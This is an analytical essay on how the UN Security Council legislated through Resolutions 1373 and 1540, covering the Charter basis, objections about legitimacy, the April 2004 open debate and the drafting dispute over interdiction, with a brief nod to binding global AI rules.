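# How the UN Security Council wins acceptance for binding rules: Resolution 1540, similar texts and artificial intelligence

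## How the Security Council makes law for all states, and why many object

The United Nations Security Council has primary responsibility for international peace and security. It has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and each can veto a decision. The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. A substantive decision needs nine votes and no veto, and it binds all 193 UN members, including the 178 that had no vote on it.

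For most of its history the Council used this power on particular crises. But in 2001, on terrorism, and in 2004, on weapons of mass destruction, it ordered every state to change its own laws. Few governments objected to the aims, but many disliked the method, and a government that dislikes the method can comply late, badly or not at all. Anyone who wants binding worldwide rules on artificial intelligence faces the same choice between a treaty, which binds only the states that join it, and a Council decision, which binds every state but loses some goodwill.

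### What the Charter allows

The Council's power rests on a few provisions of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, and Ahlström explains them in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*. Under Article 24, the members give the Council primary responsibility for peace and agree that it acts on their behalf, so that the UN can move promptly. Under Article 25, they agree to "accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". Article 25 creates no duty when the Council only recommends or calls for something. The article ends with the words "in accordance with the present Charter", which some read to mean that a state must obey only decisions that the Council had the power to take. Other lawyers reject that reading because it would let each government judge for itself whether the Council had that power.

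The Council's power to bind states comes from Chapter VII of the Charter. Under Article 39, the Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of armed force under Article 41, such as economic sanctions, or military action under Article 42 if those measures are inadequate. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004) note in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* that, under Article 103, Chapter VII decisions override a state's other treaty obligations. They add that the Council rarely names the article it is using, so a text that invokes Chapter VII as a whole can leave governments unsure whether military force might follow.

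### What makes a decision legislation

Security Council legislation is a Council decision that imposes general duties on all states, for no fixed period and with no tie to one conflict or country. By contrast, the Council's 1999 sanctions on Afghanistan targeted one country for refusing to hand over Osama bin Laden, and would lose their purpose once it complied. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst write that a legislative resolution addresses a form of behaviour, while an ordinary one addresses a particular instance of it. Even the Council's bold decisions to create war crimes tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda each responded to one conflict. Talmon (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislature*, concedes that a legislative resolution should in principle also lapse once it has achieved its purpose, but nobody can see an end to terrorism or to the spread of weapons.

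Scholars disagree about which resolutions belong in this category. Hou (2023), Matthew Happold and Talmon all include Resolution 1373. Hou also includes the Council's resolutions on migrant smuggling. Happold included Resolution 1422 (2002), on peacekeepers and the International Criminal Court, but Talmon leaves it out.

### Resolution 1373, the baseline

The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. It did so without an open debate, in which states outside the Council may speak. The resolution required all states to stop the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' funds, deny them safe haven, tighten border controls and help with one another's investigations. States also had to report on their progress to a new Counter-Terrorism Committee. In the preamble the Council called the attacks, "like any act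 of international terrorism", a threat to international peace. Aston (2002) singles out that phrase as the point where the Council went beyond the immediate situation. The following month, Costa Rica's delegate told the General Assembly that "for the first time in history, the Security Council enacted legislation".

Much of Resolution 1373 was not new. Its drafters took core duties from a convention against the financing of terrorism that states had negotiated and the General Assembly had adopted in 1999. Szasz (2002), in *The Security Council Starts Legislating*, notes the awkward fact that the United States, which initiated the resolution, had signed the convention but had not yet sent it to its own Senate. The Council called on states to join the convention but did not order them to. The sponsors also left terrorism undefined. They wanted a quick vote, and a definition would have reopened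 an argument that had held up the Assembly's lawyers for years.

Governments took this calmly. Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador who chaired the new committee, told the Council that states had come to him with questions about substance and "not with complaints about the Security Council", though he thought they might well have complained. Johnstone (2008), in *Legislation and Adjudication in the UN Security Council*, credits the mood after the attacks, which made quick adoption possible and tolerable. Because Resolution 1373 followed a recent catastrophe and drew on a negotiated treaty, it is weak evidence that states will accept Council legislation in general.

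Talmon reports that the Council's president nonetheless told a press conference in April 2004 that more legislative work of this kind lay ahead.

### What Resolution 1540 requires

The UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)* on 28 April 2004, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The resolution places three duties on every state. States must give no support to non-state actors who try to obtain, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. They must adopt and enforce laws that forbid such activity. They must also set up domestic controls to account for and physically protect sensitive materials, police borders, and regulate exports and trans-shipment. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which includes a company shipping goods without a permit as well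 as a terrorist group. The other operative (numbered) paragraphs create a monitoring body, the 1540 Committee, and call for a first report within six months. They also preserve states' rights and duties under existing weapons treaties and invite states with the means to help those without. In *Security Council Resolution 1540*, Datan (2005) reads only the first three operative paragraphs as legally binding on states and the rest as having political weight.

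### Does the Council have the power?

Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, notes that Resolution 1540 drew much stronger reactions than Resolution 1373 had. The deepest objection was that the Charter gives the Council no power to legislate. Chesterman (2006), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, reports that Thomas Franck told a 2004 panel that the delegates who founded the UN at San Francisco did not intend a world government. Chesterman himself concluded that the qualities that help the Council act as a police officer are faults in a legislator. Happold went further and argued that the Council may use Chapter VII only in response to a specific situation. Rules on weapons face an extra difficulty because, as Ahlström notes in a footnote, the Charter gives both the Council and the General Assembly only an advisory role on the general level of armaments.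 He also notes that the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a state is bound only by the limits on arms it has accepted.

Ahlström still supports the power. Article 39 covers "any threat to the peace", so the restriction to specific situations comes from the Council's past habits, not the wording. The list of measures in Article 41 is open-ended. The Yugoslavia tribunal, in its *Tadić* judgment of 1995, found that the Council had acted within the Charter in creating it. This finding is weaker support than it seems, since the Council created the tribunal in response to one war. Talmon also invokes the rule that later practice counts in interpreting a treaty, and he lists Szasz, Christian Tomuschat and Aston as opposing Happold and his allies on how far the Council may go. Opinio Juris' *Legislator of Last Resort* (2007) defends the power on narrower grounds, arguing that non-proliferation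 is a well-defined field close to the Council's peace mandate, so a power to legislate there need not become a power to legislate on everything.

Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, takes the middle position that the Council has no general legislative power but its resolutions still bind, as a questionable use of powers it does have. Most of these writers think the textual case for the power is stronger than the case against it. The textual case settles what the Council may order, but not whether governments will put any effort into carrying out its orders.

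### An unrepresentative body

In February 2006, Brazil's delegate complained of "a legislative activity that concerns us all", a remark that *A Quest for Legitimacy* (Ahrnens 2007) takes as its starting point. The Council's fifteen members had written rules for all states, and five of them could block any amendment. Johnstone reports that some critics by then spoke of an "imperial" Council and of "hegemonic international law", meaning law that a dominant power makes for others.

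Defenders cite Article 24, under which all member states agreed, on joining, that the Council has primary responsibility for peace and acts on their behalf. The permanent five also cannot legislate alone, because a resolution needs nine votes, including at least four from elected members. Johnstone adds that if democracy means the will of the people, giving each state one vote, as in the General Assembly, would not make an institution more democratic.

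That is a fair reply to the charge of illegality, but it does little for a government that had no say. Chesterman judges that even enlarging the Council to twenty-four members would not solve the problem. Franck proposed, more modestly, that the Council's rules of procedure require it to consult regional and interest groups whenever it plans a resolution of general effect. Johnstone (2025) would create a rotating group of fifteen "Friends of the Security Council" to monitor it, much as an opposition monitors the government in a parliament. Both proposals leave the Council's voting unchanged and try to widen the debate before a vote.

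### The same duties for unequal states

Resolution 1540 imposed the same three duties on every state, whether it had a nuclear industry or only a few dozen customs officers. Wang cites a 2016 report in which the 1540 Committee counted 64,076 possible measures, or 332 for each of the 193 UN members. The five permanent members voted for a text that did not oblige them to give up any warheads. Marschik's complaint is about how the rule was made, since international law traditionally treats the states that create a norm as legal equals and Council legislation sets that principle aside.

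The best answer to these objections is that Resolution 1540 sets the goals and lets each government choose how to meet them. States must adopt "appropriate effective" laws "in accordance with their national procedures", and the American delegate promised that no state would have to join a treaty against its will. Opinio Juris adds that a uniform rule respects formal equality because it binds strong and weak states alike. But the freedom to choose measures is most useful to a ministry with enough staff to exercise it. The resolution does not define "appropriate" or "effective", so a small state could work for years without knowing whether it had done enough. Ahlström thought that even the terms the resolution does define might raise more questions than they answered.

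### Going around the treaty process

A state can normally refuse to sign a treaty, and it can escape a rule of customary law by objecting persistently while the rule is forming. Marschik's central point is that Council legislation removes both options. In the title of a 2004 article, Roberto Lavalle called Resolution 1540 "a novel, if awkward, exercise in international law-making".

Supporters reply that treaties are slow and that the existing ones left a gap concerning private actors. The Law of the Sea Convention took twelve years to negotiate. Szasz points to the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty, which cannot take effect until forty-four listed states ratify it, including some that firmly oppose it. Ahlström explains that governments wrote the nuclear and biological treaties mainly to stop weapons spreading between states. But the Aum Shinrikyo sect used nerve agent in Tokyo in 1995, and the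 private supply network of the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan was exposed in 2003. Datan adds that UN talks on a nuclear terrorism treaty had stalled, so even states uneasy about Council legislation accepted that the Council had to act.

This reply is stronger on the gap in the law than on urgency. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 seven months after President George W. Bush called for a resolution in September 2003, which is fast for a treaty but slow for an emergency, and left time for consultation. Talmon also rejects Nico Krisch's claim that the Council has in fact replaced ordinary law-making. China voted for Resolution 1540 to fill the gap temporarily, but still wanted a treaty in the longer run.

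### How a legitimacy cost shows itself

No court routinely settles these disputes. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst conclude that everyone must treat a resolution as valid unless the International Court of Justice takes up a case and agrees to judge the Council. In practice, governments decide, since, as Chesterman notes, they can refuse to comply if they think the Council has gone too far. For Ahlström too, the main sign of whether states have accepted a resolution of doubtful authority is how far they implement it.

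A legitimacy cost is the loss of acceptance, cooperation or compliance that follows when states think the wrong body made a rule, or made it in the wrong way. The earliest sign is a reservation stated on the record, either in a debate or in an explanation of vote, where a Council member says why it voted as it did and how it reads the text. Such statements are easy to make, but a government can cite them later. States may then report late to the monitoring committee, or report on time but say almost nothing. They may leave their national laws unchanged, or pass new ones with no penalties and no one to enforce them. Finally, they may comply with one resolution but refuse to let it serve as a precedent for the next. Wang thinks this happened after Resolution 1540. He says the Council learned its lesson and has largely avoided legislating in the past decade, although he also blames worsening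 relations among the major powers.

Missed deadlines and thin legislation are easy to misread. Ahlström took them as evidence that states were far from accepting Resolution 1540, but a report can equally be late because the office preparing it has too few lawyers. Datan, writing a year after the resolution was adopted, saw good cooperation and states asking for advice, and suspected that the remaining distrust concerned the process more than the outcome. The clearest evidence that doubts about legitimacy reduce compliance would be a state that has the means to comply, has objected publicly to the Council's method, and then delays.

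### Fair procedure and good results

States can accept a rule because they had a fair hearing when it was made, or because it works. Johnstone's 2008 article uses a definition of legitimacy in which the reason to comply does not depend on whether a particular rule is good. A fair procedure can provide such a reason, so that a government that lost the argument complies anyway because it was heard and expects to be heard next time. Acceptance based on results can come faster, but it lasts only as long as the results do, or as long as the fear that produced the rule.

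Johnstone argues that better deliberation makes Council legislation more effective, because such regimes cannot be carried out without broad support. In 2008 he thought the regimes under Resolutions 1267, 1373 and 1540 were at risk of collapse for lack of that support. They survived, which suggests either that he overrated the danger or that states can tolerate for a long time a rule whose source they do not much like. In *Restoring the Legitimacy of the Security Council*, Johnstone (2024) shifts his emphasis and traces the Council's legitimacy crisis mainly to its failure to act on many threats, which more consultation alone would not repair.

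Resolution 1373, adopted seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, had relied mostly on the second kind of acceptance. The sponsors of Resolution 1540 needed more of the first kind, because they had no such recent attack to point to and had begun by negotiating among the five permanent members behind closed doors.

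## The open debate of 22 April 2004 and what it changed

The five permanent members kept the draft of Resolution 1540 largely to themselves from October 2003 until March 2004. The elected members then had about five weeks to consider it. Other UN member states had one day of public debate, six days before the vote, and by then the sponsors had made their larger concessions.

### From Bush's proposal to the March draft

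On 23 September 2003, President Bush asked the Council for a resolution calling on every UN member to criminalise the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, enact strict export controls and secure sensitive materials at home. Two days later Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, told the General Assembly that the Council had not addressed proliferation for ten years and that it was time it did. Datan, who traced the resolution's successive drafts, found that the United Kingdom had already circulated a paper within the European Union in early 2003 on a possible Counter-Proliferation Committee. The paper drew on experience with the committee that monitored Resolution 1373.

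The permanent members circulated a first draft among themselves in October. Two more followed on 16 and 19 December. American, Russian and combined versions reportedly existed, and new wording appeared as often as every three or four days. Datan describes the talks as formally closed but intentionally porous. Elected members, other governments, journalists and campaigners could follow the drafts and comment on them, but could not take part in the negotiations.

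The early drafts named the three main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and later ones replaced the names with a general reference. None of the early drafts mentioned disarmament, which was odd because UN texts on these weapons usually do. Datan suspects that the American and British drafters expected a demand for such a reference and held it back as something to concede. She has no direct evidence for this, and she allows that they may have thought disarmament irrelevant. If she is right, the sponsors had already planned to make the most visible concession of the negotiation.

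Syria had put forward a draft on behalf of the Arab states that also aimed to keep these weapons from terrorist groups. It was in final form for a vote by 29 December 2003. At the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), the open debate of 22 April, Syria's delegate complained that the Council had still not adopted it.

### Opening the talks

In March 2004 the sponsors took their draft to the ten elected members of the UN Security Council. The version of 24 March no longer contained the word "interdict", which China had wanted removed. The sponsors also met the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of mostly developing states, and several regional groups. The Philippine delegate told the Council that he welcomed these meetings, at which the sponsors discussed "what is in the text and what is not in the text".

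Campaigners wanted a public session as well. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom and the Lawyers' Committee on Nuclear Policy obtained early drafts. Through Abolition 2000, a network that campaigns against nuclear weapons, they urged supporters to write to Council members and foreign ministries. According to Datan, the campaign also produced suggested wording for every Council member, a legal memorandum, a letter of appeal, and statements to UN correspondents in New York on 31 March.

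Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland formally requested an open debate. New Zealand's delegate told the Security Council that states would not accept the resolution unless the Council could "dispel any impression of negotiations behind closed doors". It is hard to tell how much the campaigners contributed. Brazil, Algeria and Benin credited the governments that had asked, while China and Spain, both on the Council, said they had already favoured an open debate. Datan gives civil society a large share of the credit, but she had spent years working for non-governmental organisations, which may have inclined her to do so. The campaign probably strengthened a demand that several governments already had reasons to make.

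On 8 April Brazil, an elected member, circulated a non-paper, or unofficial proposal, with an alternative approach. Its delegate wanted the resolution to avoid the term "non-proliferation" and refer instead to non-access, non-transfer and non-availability of weapons to non-state actors. "Non-proliferation" is tied to the bargain in the nuclear treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for a commitment to disarmament and access to peaceful technology. A resolution that used the word but left out the rest of the bargain was bound to irritate the states that had accepted it. Spain, a co-sponsor, replied that "non-proliferation" was the right word because states, as well as private dealers, can supply weapons. Brazil's delegate told the UN Security Council that the sponsors had been willing to consider the non-paper but "were not really responsive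 to it". On 20 April Brazil proposed a small number of amendments instead, and two days later the text included only a few of its proposals.

The sponsors had issued a revised draft on 15 April. The American delegate said that, as a result of discussions inside and outside the Council, the draft now recognised the importance of disarmament obligations, made clear that no state would have to adopt treaties it had not joined, and gave more prominence to peaceful dialogue. Sometime after March, the drafters also changed a call to "counter" the threat of proliferation to one to "address" it, which Datan reads as a move towards prevention and cooperation.

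### What the speakers said

Fifty-one delegations spoke on 22 April, just over a quarter of the UN's 191 members. Fifteen were Council members and thirty-six were not. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, an account by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, overstates the share as more than a third. Germany's ambassador, who was presiding, asked speakers to keep to four minutes. The debate lasted just under five hours, according to the times in the United Nations press release *Concerns over Draft's Implications Balanced by Widespread Agreement with Intent*. Some delegates spoke for many governments, Ireland for the European Union and Malaysia for the Non-Aligned Movement.

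The Philippine delegate spoke first and argued for holding the debate, saying, "Those who are bound should be heard." He told the UN Security Council that most of the states affected made no weapons of mass destruction and had nothing to proliferate, yet would carry the same obligations as those that did. He said his government accepted the sponsors' assurances "as articles of faith", including that the draft would not weaken existing treaties, prevent future ones or authorise enforcement by itself. Pakistan's delegate was less trusting and complained that the sponsors had given assurances in the consultations but had been reluctant to write most of them into the draft.

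Hardly anyone disputed the aim, but speakers disagreed over who should make the rule. Pakistan's delegate questioned whether the Council had any right to prescribe legislation, and argued that existing treaties already covered most of the danger. He said that a body in which five nuclear powers hold vetoes was not the most appropriate one to oversee non-proliferation or disarmament. Pakistan also had its own interests to protect. It has nuclear weapons and has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its delegate acknowledged to the Council that his country had recently broken up a smuggling network involving its own nationals.

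India's objection carried weight because India had shown its concern about the threat by steering two resolutions on keeping these weapons from terrorists through the General Assembly, both adopted by consensus. Its delegate warned the UN Security Council that legislating under Chapter VII could upset the balance between the Council and the Assembly, and asked, "who will monitor the monitors?" He also complained that reporting under Resolution 1373 and the earlier sanctions resolution on the Taliban and al-Qaeda had produced repetitive paperwork "without commensurate results on the ground".

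Indonesia's delegate said that states can take on legal obligations only voluntarily, and Iran's delegate said that the Charter gives the Security Council no authority to act as a global legislature. Algeria's delegate agreed with them about the Charter but argued that the Council could act this once, because the threat was urgent and no binding rules existed, provided that governments also began negotiating a treaty. Switzerland likewise said that a legislative role for the Council was acceptable only in exceptional circumstances. These states could vote for the resolution, or accept it, without conceding that the Council could do the same again.

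South Africa's main worry was how the duties would work. Its own export law and the existing control regimes rely on lists of regulated items, and the draft had no list. Its delegate told the UN Security Council that without one, the obligations might reach hospitals, universities, veterinary clinics and agricultural research centres. He added that a smuggler would use a front company, so stopping a sale depended more on shared intelligence than on whether an item was controlled. The United Nations press release also reports that South Africa called global legislation by the Council "unjust and unsustainable", but the verbatim record of its speech contains no such words. The presiding ambassador had invited delegations to circulate longer written statements, which may explain the difference.

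Delegates from every region complained about how the draft treated disarmament. South Africa's delegate found only "a passing reference", and Iran's called it cosmetic. Algeria's delegate reminded the UN Security Council that the five nuclear powers had made an unequivocal commitment in 2000 to eliminate their stockpiles. Benin's delegate traced the whole danger to the accumulation of such weapons. The British delegate answered that adding too many issues would risk deadlock. Spain's delegate argued that no wording in this resolution would make a nuclear power disarm any faster. That was probably true, but it also meant that the sponsors could add the wording without giving up much.

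Some delegations made incompatible requests. India's delegate said his country would accept no obligation arising from treaties it had not signed, and Pakistan took the same position. Iran's delegate criticised the draft for failing to require states outside the weapons treaties to join them. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, wanted the Council to ask all states, including non-parties, to promote those treaties.

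Egypt and Malaysia spoke after the lunch break, Malaysia on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement. Pakistan, Indonesia, Iran and Syria had already endorsed the Movement's statement. Syria's delegate emphasized the Movement's view that the resolution must accord fully with Article 25 of the Charter. He also told the Council that members of the Movement had raised questions and doubts when they met the sponsors, and that he wanted more such meetings before the vote.

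That request conflicted with the timetable. The American delegate had referred that morning to the resolution that the Council "will adopt in the coming days". Indonesia's delegate later pointed out that the permanent five had taken several months over the draft and that other governments needed time to study it in their capitals. Iran's delegate warned against a "hasty and inconclusive process", and Peru's delegate said that the text needed the support of a critical mass of countries to be legitimate.

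### Requests and outcomes

All fifteen members voted for the resolution on 28 April, at the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004). The Philippines, which had called for more clarity six days earlier, had since become a co-sponsor. The table compares the main requests with the adopted text. The dates come from the speeches at the two meetings and from Datan's chronology.

| Request | Main advocates | Adopted text | Outcome | Before or after the debate |
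|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer to disarmament | Algeria, Brazil, Germany, South Africa, Indonesia, Iran and many others | Two references in the preamble, none in the operative paragraphs | Partly granted | First reference before, second after |
| Avoid the term "non-proliferation" | Brazil | The term remains | Refused | No change |
| Respect the independence of national legislatures | Brazil | States adopt laws "in accordance with their national procedures" | Partly granted | Probably after |
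| Create no duty to join treaties | Pakistan, India | Treaty language covers only states that are parties | Granted | Before |
| Press states outside the treaties to support or join them | European Union, Iran | No such language | Refused | No change |
| Give the resolution no retroactive effect | Pakistan | The preamble includes "henceforth" | Granted | Principle before, word probably after |
| Begin parallel treaty negotiations | Algeria, with support from Switzerland and New Zealand | No such call | Refused | No change |
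| Mention zones free of weapons of mass destruction | Algeria, Iran, Syria | No mention | Refused | No change |
| Provide a common list of controlled items | South Africa, Peru | States draw up national lists | Refused | No change |
| Count combat aircraft as a means of delivery | Iran | Only missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems count | Refused | No change |
| Guarantee individuals access to national courts | Sweden | No such guarantee | Refused | No change |
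| Limit Chapter VII to the first three operative paragraphs | Brazil, Algeria, Benin | Chapter VII covers the whole text | Refused | No change |
| Give the monitoring committee more than six months | Chile, Germany, United Kingdom, European Union, Canada | Up to two years | Granted | After |

The first disarmament reference repeats a January 1992 statement by the Council's president that all states need to meet their arms control and disarmament obligations. The second, which Datan dates to the days after the debate, encourages states to implement fully the disarmament treaties "to which they are party". Both are in the preamble, so neither creates a duty. After the vote, Germany's ambassador said he would have liked disarmament in the operative section as well, and Algeria's ambassador said the reference should have been stronger.

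The addition of "henceforth" is harder to date. Pakistan's delegate welcomed it on 28 April, explaining that it meant the resolution would apply only to events after its adoption. This assurance was valuable because the Khan network had been exposed only months before. But on 22 April the Philippine delegate had already praised the draft for not being retroactive, and the American delegate had said that it set a standard for the future and did not judge past actions. The principle was therefore in place before the debate, even if the word was added later.

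The phrase about national procedures was probably added after the open debate. On 22 April Brazil was still asking for better language in the second operative paragraph, to take account of the independence of national congresses. Six days later Pakistan's delegate told the UN Security Council that the paragraph now specified that legislation was a matter for national action. Brazil got only part of what it wanted, because parliaments must still pass the laws, though they can follow their usual procedures.

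The drafters also removed a reference to the "illicit acquisition" of weapons before the vote. The phrase had been in drafts since January and was still there on 15 April. It implied that some acquisition might be lawful, which, as Datan notes, conflicts with the disarmament goal of the treaties.

Algeria's call for parallel treaty talks was the most substantial request to fail. A treaty would have given every government a say in the permanent rules and made the resolution a stopgap, as New Zealand's delegate described the resolution. The British delegate had said that the draft did not rule out future arrangements, but that its implementation should not have to wait for them. After the vote, Chile and Pakistan told the UN Security Council that they still wanted negotiations. Pakistan's delegate hoped these talks would relieve the Council of the "exceptional responsibilities" it had taken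 on.

### Did the debate shape the text?

The sponsors thought the consultation had worked. The British ambassador told the UN Security Council that the sponsors had tried to work closely with Council members and, "perhaps uniquely", with the wider membership. Germany, which was not a sponsor and had less reason to praise the process, also said the text had improved once the sponsors showed it to other Council members and to many states outside the Council.

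The timing supports a more sceptical view. Before anyone spoke in public, the sponsors had already dropped interdiction, protected states outside the treaties and added the first mention of disarmament. The changes that followed the debate were smaller, and each was supported by a state with a vote on the UN Security Council. Brazil wanted respect for national procedures, Germany and Algeria wanted more on disarmament, and the United Kingdom, itself a sponsor, supported the longer term for the committee. Pakistan's delegate told the Council that the sponsors had grouped the binding paragraphs together "at our request".

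Requests that came only from states outside the Council were much less successful. The Council did not grant South Africa's request for a list, Sweden's for a guarantee of access to courts, or Iran's on combat aircraft. India did get protection from treaties it had not signed, but Pakistan, a Council member, had pressed for the same thing. On this evidence, a state without a vote got the change it wanted when a Council member wanted it too.

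The sponsors made concessions partly because they wanted a unanimous vote. On 22 April all five permanent members, along with Spain, Romania and Germany, spoke in favour, and Chile, Angola and the Philippines were close to doing so. The sponsors could therefore have found the nine votes they needed without Pakistan, Brazil or Algeria. The American delegate later stressed that the Council had adopted the resolution unanimously, "with all that implies". Pakistan, as a Council member, could have prevented unanimity, but India was not on the Council and had no vote.

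The debate may still have had some effect before it began. By the end of March the sponsors knew that campaigners were demanding a public session, where a draft with no reference to disarmament would have been embarrassing to defend. The first reference appeared between then and 15 April. This timing is only circumstantial evidence, since elected members were asking for the same thing in private. The second reference is better evidence, because members had been pressing for more on disarmament for weeks and the sponsors gave way only after many delegations had asked for it in public.

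Private bargaining with Council members explains more of the final wording than the debate does. The debate still gave governments a public record of what the sponsors had promised, and the sponsors learned from it which objections were widespread and which came from only one or two states. But it came too late to reopen the basic design. The six days before the vote were enough to add a line to the preamble, but not for capitals to study the text and send back instructions, as Indonesia had asked.

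### Who stayed dissatisfied

In the debate on 22 April, India supported the draft resolution's purpose and said it would control its own exports, but it would not accept externally prescribed norms on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction. India had no vote to explain, so it sent the Council a letter dated 27 April, the day before the resolution was adopted. This was the closest a state outside the Council could come to an explanation of vote. The president drew members' attention to photocopies of the letter immediately before the vote, and the Council issued it as document S/2004/329.

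Pakistan voted in favour and welcomed the revisions at length, but its delegate told the UN Security Council that it "cannot legislate for the world". This was consistent with his vote because he read the resolution as setting an aim and leaving the laws to states. Brazil's delegate acknowledged that the sponsors had taken up several of his country's contributions, but he still saw no need to place the whole text under the Charter's enforcement provisions.

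Brazil kept up its criticism after the vote. Datan reports that in autumn 2004 it told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that the resolution had failed to reflect the balance between non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful cooperation. Brazil had asked for this balance on 22 April. It also complained about Council legislation in February 2006, although it had been consulted on the resolution, had won some changes and had voted for it.

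The Council held another open debate on the resolution in February 2007. Reaching Critical Will reports that Indonesia was still uneasy about the legislative role the Council had assumed, and that Cuba objected to provisions it called deliberately ambiguous. South Africa, Iran, Indonesia and Cuba again argued that governments were neglecting disarmament. By then these states were also discussing how to carry out the resolution, and South Africa and Indonesia pointed out that small states found the reporting difficult.

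## The removal of interdiction from the draft of Resolution 1540

The sponsors cut the word "interdict" from the draft of 24 March 2004, as China had demanded, and so dropped a request that states stop, search or seize suspect shipments in transit. They replaced it with a phrase about cooperation against trafficking, which the American and Chinese delegates explained quite differently on the day of the vote.

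### The Proliferation Security Initiative

In December 2002 Spanish commandos boarded the *Sosan*, a Cambodian-registered ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen. Persbo and Davis (2004) explain in *Sailing Into Uncharted Waters?* that a navy may board a ship that shows no flag or proper identification, but no rule allowed anyone to confiscate this cargo. They call the failure to confiscate it the final impetus for the Proliferation Security Initiative, which President Bush announced in Kraków on 31 May 2003. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, the initiative's focus on interdiction also reflected fears that weapons programmes would multiply and that terrorists would benefit.

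The Proliferation Security Initiative has no founding treaty. Eleven states began it, and in September 2003 they agreed in Paris on interdiction principles that bind them politically but not legally. By May 2004 it had sixteen participants, and about sixty states had expressed support. China and Russia had not yet joined. The participants had held at least ten exercises. In October 2003 they had also stopped a cargo of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya, after asking the shipper's permission.

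They had to ask because the law of the sea gives a navy less authority the further a ship is from land. Persbo and Davis set out the rules zone by zone. A state has full power over ships in its internal waters. In its territorial waters, foreign ships have a right of innocent passage, but the state can usually stop one carrying weapons material if its own law makes that trade a crime. On the high seas, with few exceptions, only the state whose flag the ship flies may stop it or let others do so. The United States worked around this by signing boarding agreements with two of the largest shipping registries, Liberia in February 2004 and Panama in May.

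A Security Council resolution could have done the same for all flag states at once. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst report that in July 2004 a British parliamentary committee urged the government to seek such a resolution to settle the Initiative's legal difficulties.

Governments outside the Initiative had some reason to think that navies would act on even vague wording. Persbo and Davis point to the Council's 1998 arms embargo on Yugoslavia. Its text did not appear to allow enforcement, but NATO conducted operations to enforce it, and only Yugoslavia objected. Developing countries also had a financial stake, since many earn foreign currency by registering foreign-owned ships. Persbo and Davis saw a risk that the participants' navies would harass legitimate shipping, and they expected the nuclear powers in the Initiative to keep claiming free passage for their own nuclear cargoes.

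China's stated objection was legal, but China also had a commercial interest. *Chinese Realpolitik and the Proliferation Security Initiative*, a Jamestown Foundation paper, discusses this interest alongside China's opposition to the Initiative. Chinese companies had supplied parts and technology for Iran's ballistic missiles, and the United States had imposed sanctions on some twenty-eight Chinese firms. If a Council text had encouraged navies to stop shipments of missile parts, they might have stopped Chinese exports. China's legal argument was still a good one, and the commercial interest does not make it insincere.

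### How the wording changed

Datan preserves enough of the drafts for readers to follow the change. The right-hand column shows how much of the text fell under Chapter VII of the Charter.

| Draft | Wording on shipments | Reach of Chapter VII |
|---|---|---|
| December 2003, operative paragraph 6 | States should "cooperate to prevent, and if necessary interdict, shipments" that would contribute to proliferation | At first none; by 19 December, the two paragraphs on national laws and domestic controls |
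| January and February 2004 | "Interdict" remains | All operative paragraphs |
| 24 March 2004 | States should "take cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking" | All operative paragraphs |
| Adopted text, paragraph 9 | States should "promote dialogue and cooperation on non-proliferation" | All operative paragraphs |
| Adopted text, paragraph 10 | States should "take cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking" | All operative paragraphs |

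Under the December paragraph, states were to act only "to the extent consistent with their national legal authorities and international law and frameworks". The Initiative's own text, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Interdiction Principles for the Proliferation Security Initiative*, commits participants to act "consistent with national legal authorities and relevant international law and frameworks". The wording is so similar that the resolution's drafters almost certainly borrowed it from the Initiative.

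Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst say that the early drafts would have authorised forcible interdiction, but only where national and international law permitted it. Read strictly, that condition would have left the law unchanged. A navy that needed the flag state's consent before the resolution would still have needed it afterwards. The sponsors stood to gain the Council's approval for an activity that most UN members had not helped to design.

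The risk for other states grew in January, when the draft placed its whole operative text under Chapter VII, including the interdiction paragraph. In the December drafts, that paragraph was a request outside Chapter VII. The January version still only called on states to act, but a navy commander, or a government lawyer advising one, could now have pointed to the word "interdict" in a Chapter VII resolution.

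China was the last of the five permanent members to agree to the draft, and did so only after the word "interdiction" was removed. The replacement wording is narrower in one respect, because it covers "illicit trafficking" rather than any shipment that might contribute to proliferation, but the resolution never defines "illicit". Datan connects the new wording with a British and French view that international law permits whatever it does not expressly prohibit. On that view, the deletion would not ban interdiction, and the existing rules would still govern each boarding.

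The drafters also put dialogue first, in paragraph 9, whose basic text appeared only after December. They softened that paragraph's verb from "counter" to "address" but did not change paragraph 10, which had once contained "interdict" and still begins "Further to counter that threat".

### What governments said before the vote

On 22 April China put its success on the record by telling the UN Security Council that a reference to interdiction had been "deleted at the request of the Chinese delegation" and that the draft now rested on existing international law. Anyone who later claimed that the resolution authorised interdiction would have to explain why the Council had removed the reference.

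Cuba's delegate said the text was still ambiguous enough for some states to claim that the Council had legitimised the Initiative's interception of ships and aircraft. He complained that the great majority of governments had been given no chance to help develop the Initiative, and that the strongest military powers might use it to board foreign vessels on arbitrary criteria. Pakistan's delegate worried about a paragraph that let the Council take further decisions. He said such decisions could, under Chapter VII, authorise coercive measures "beyond national jurisdiction".

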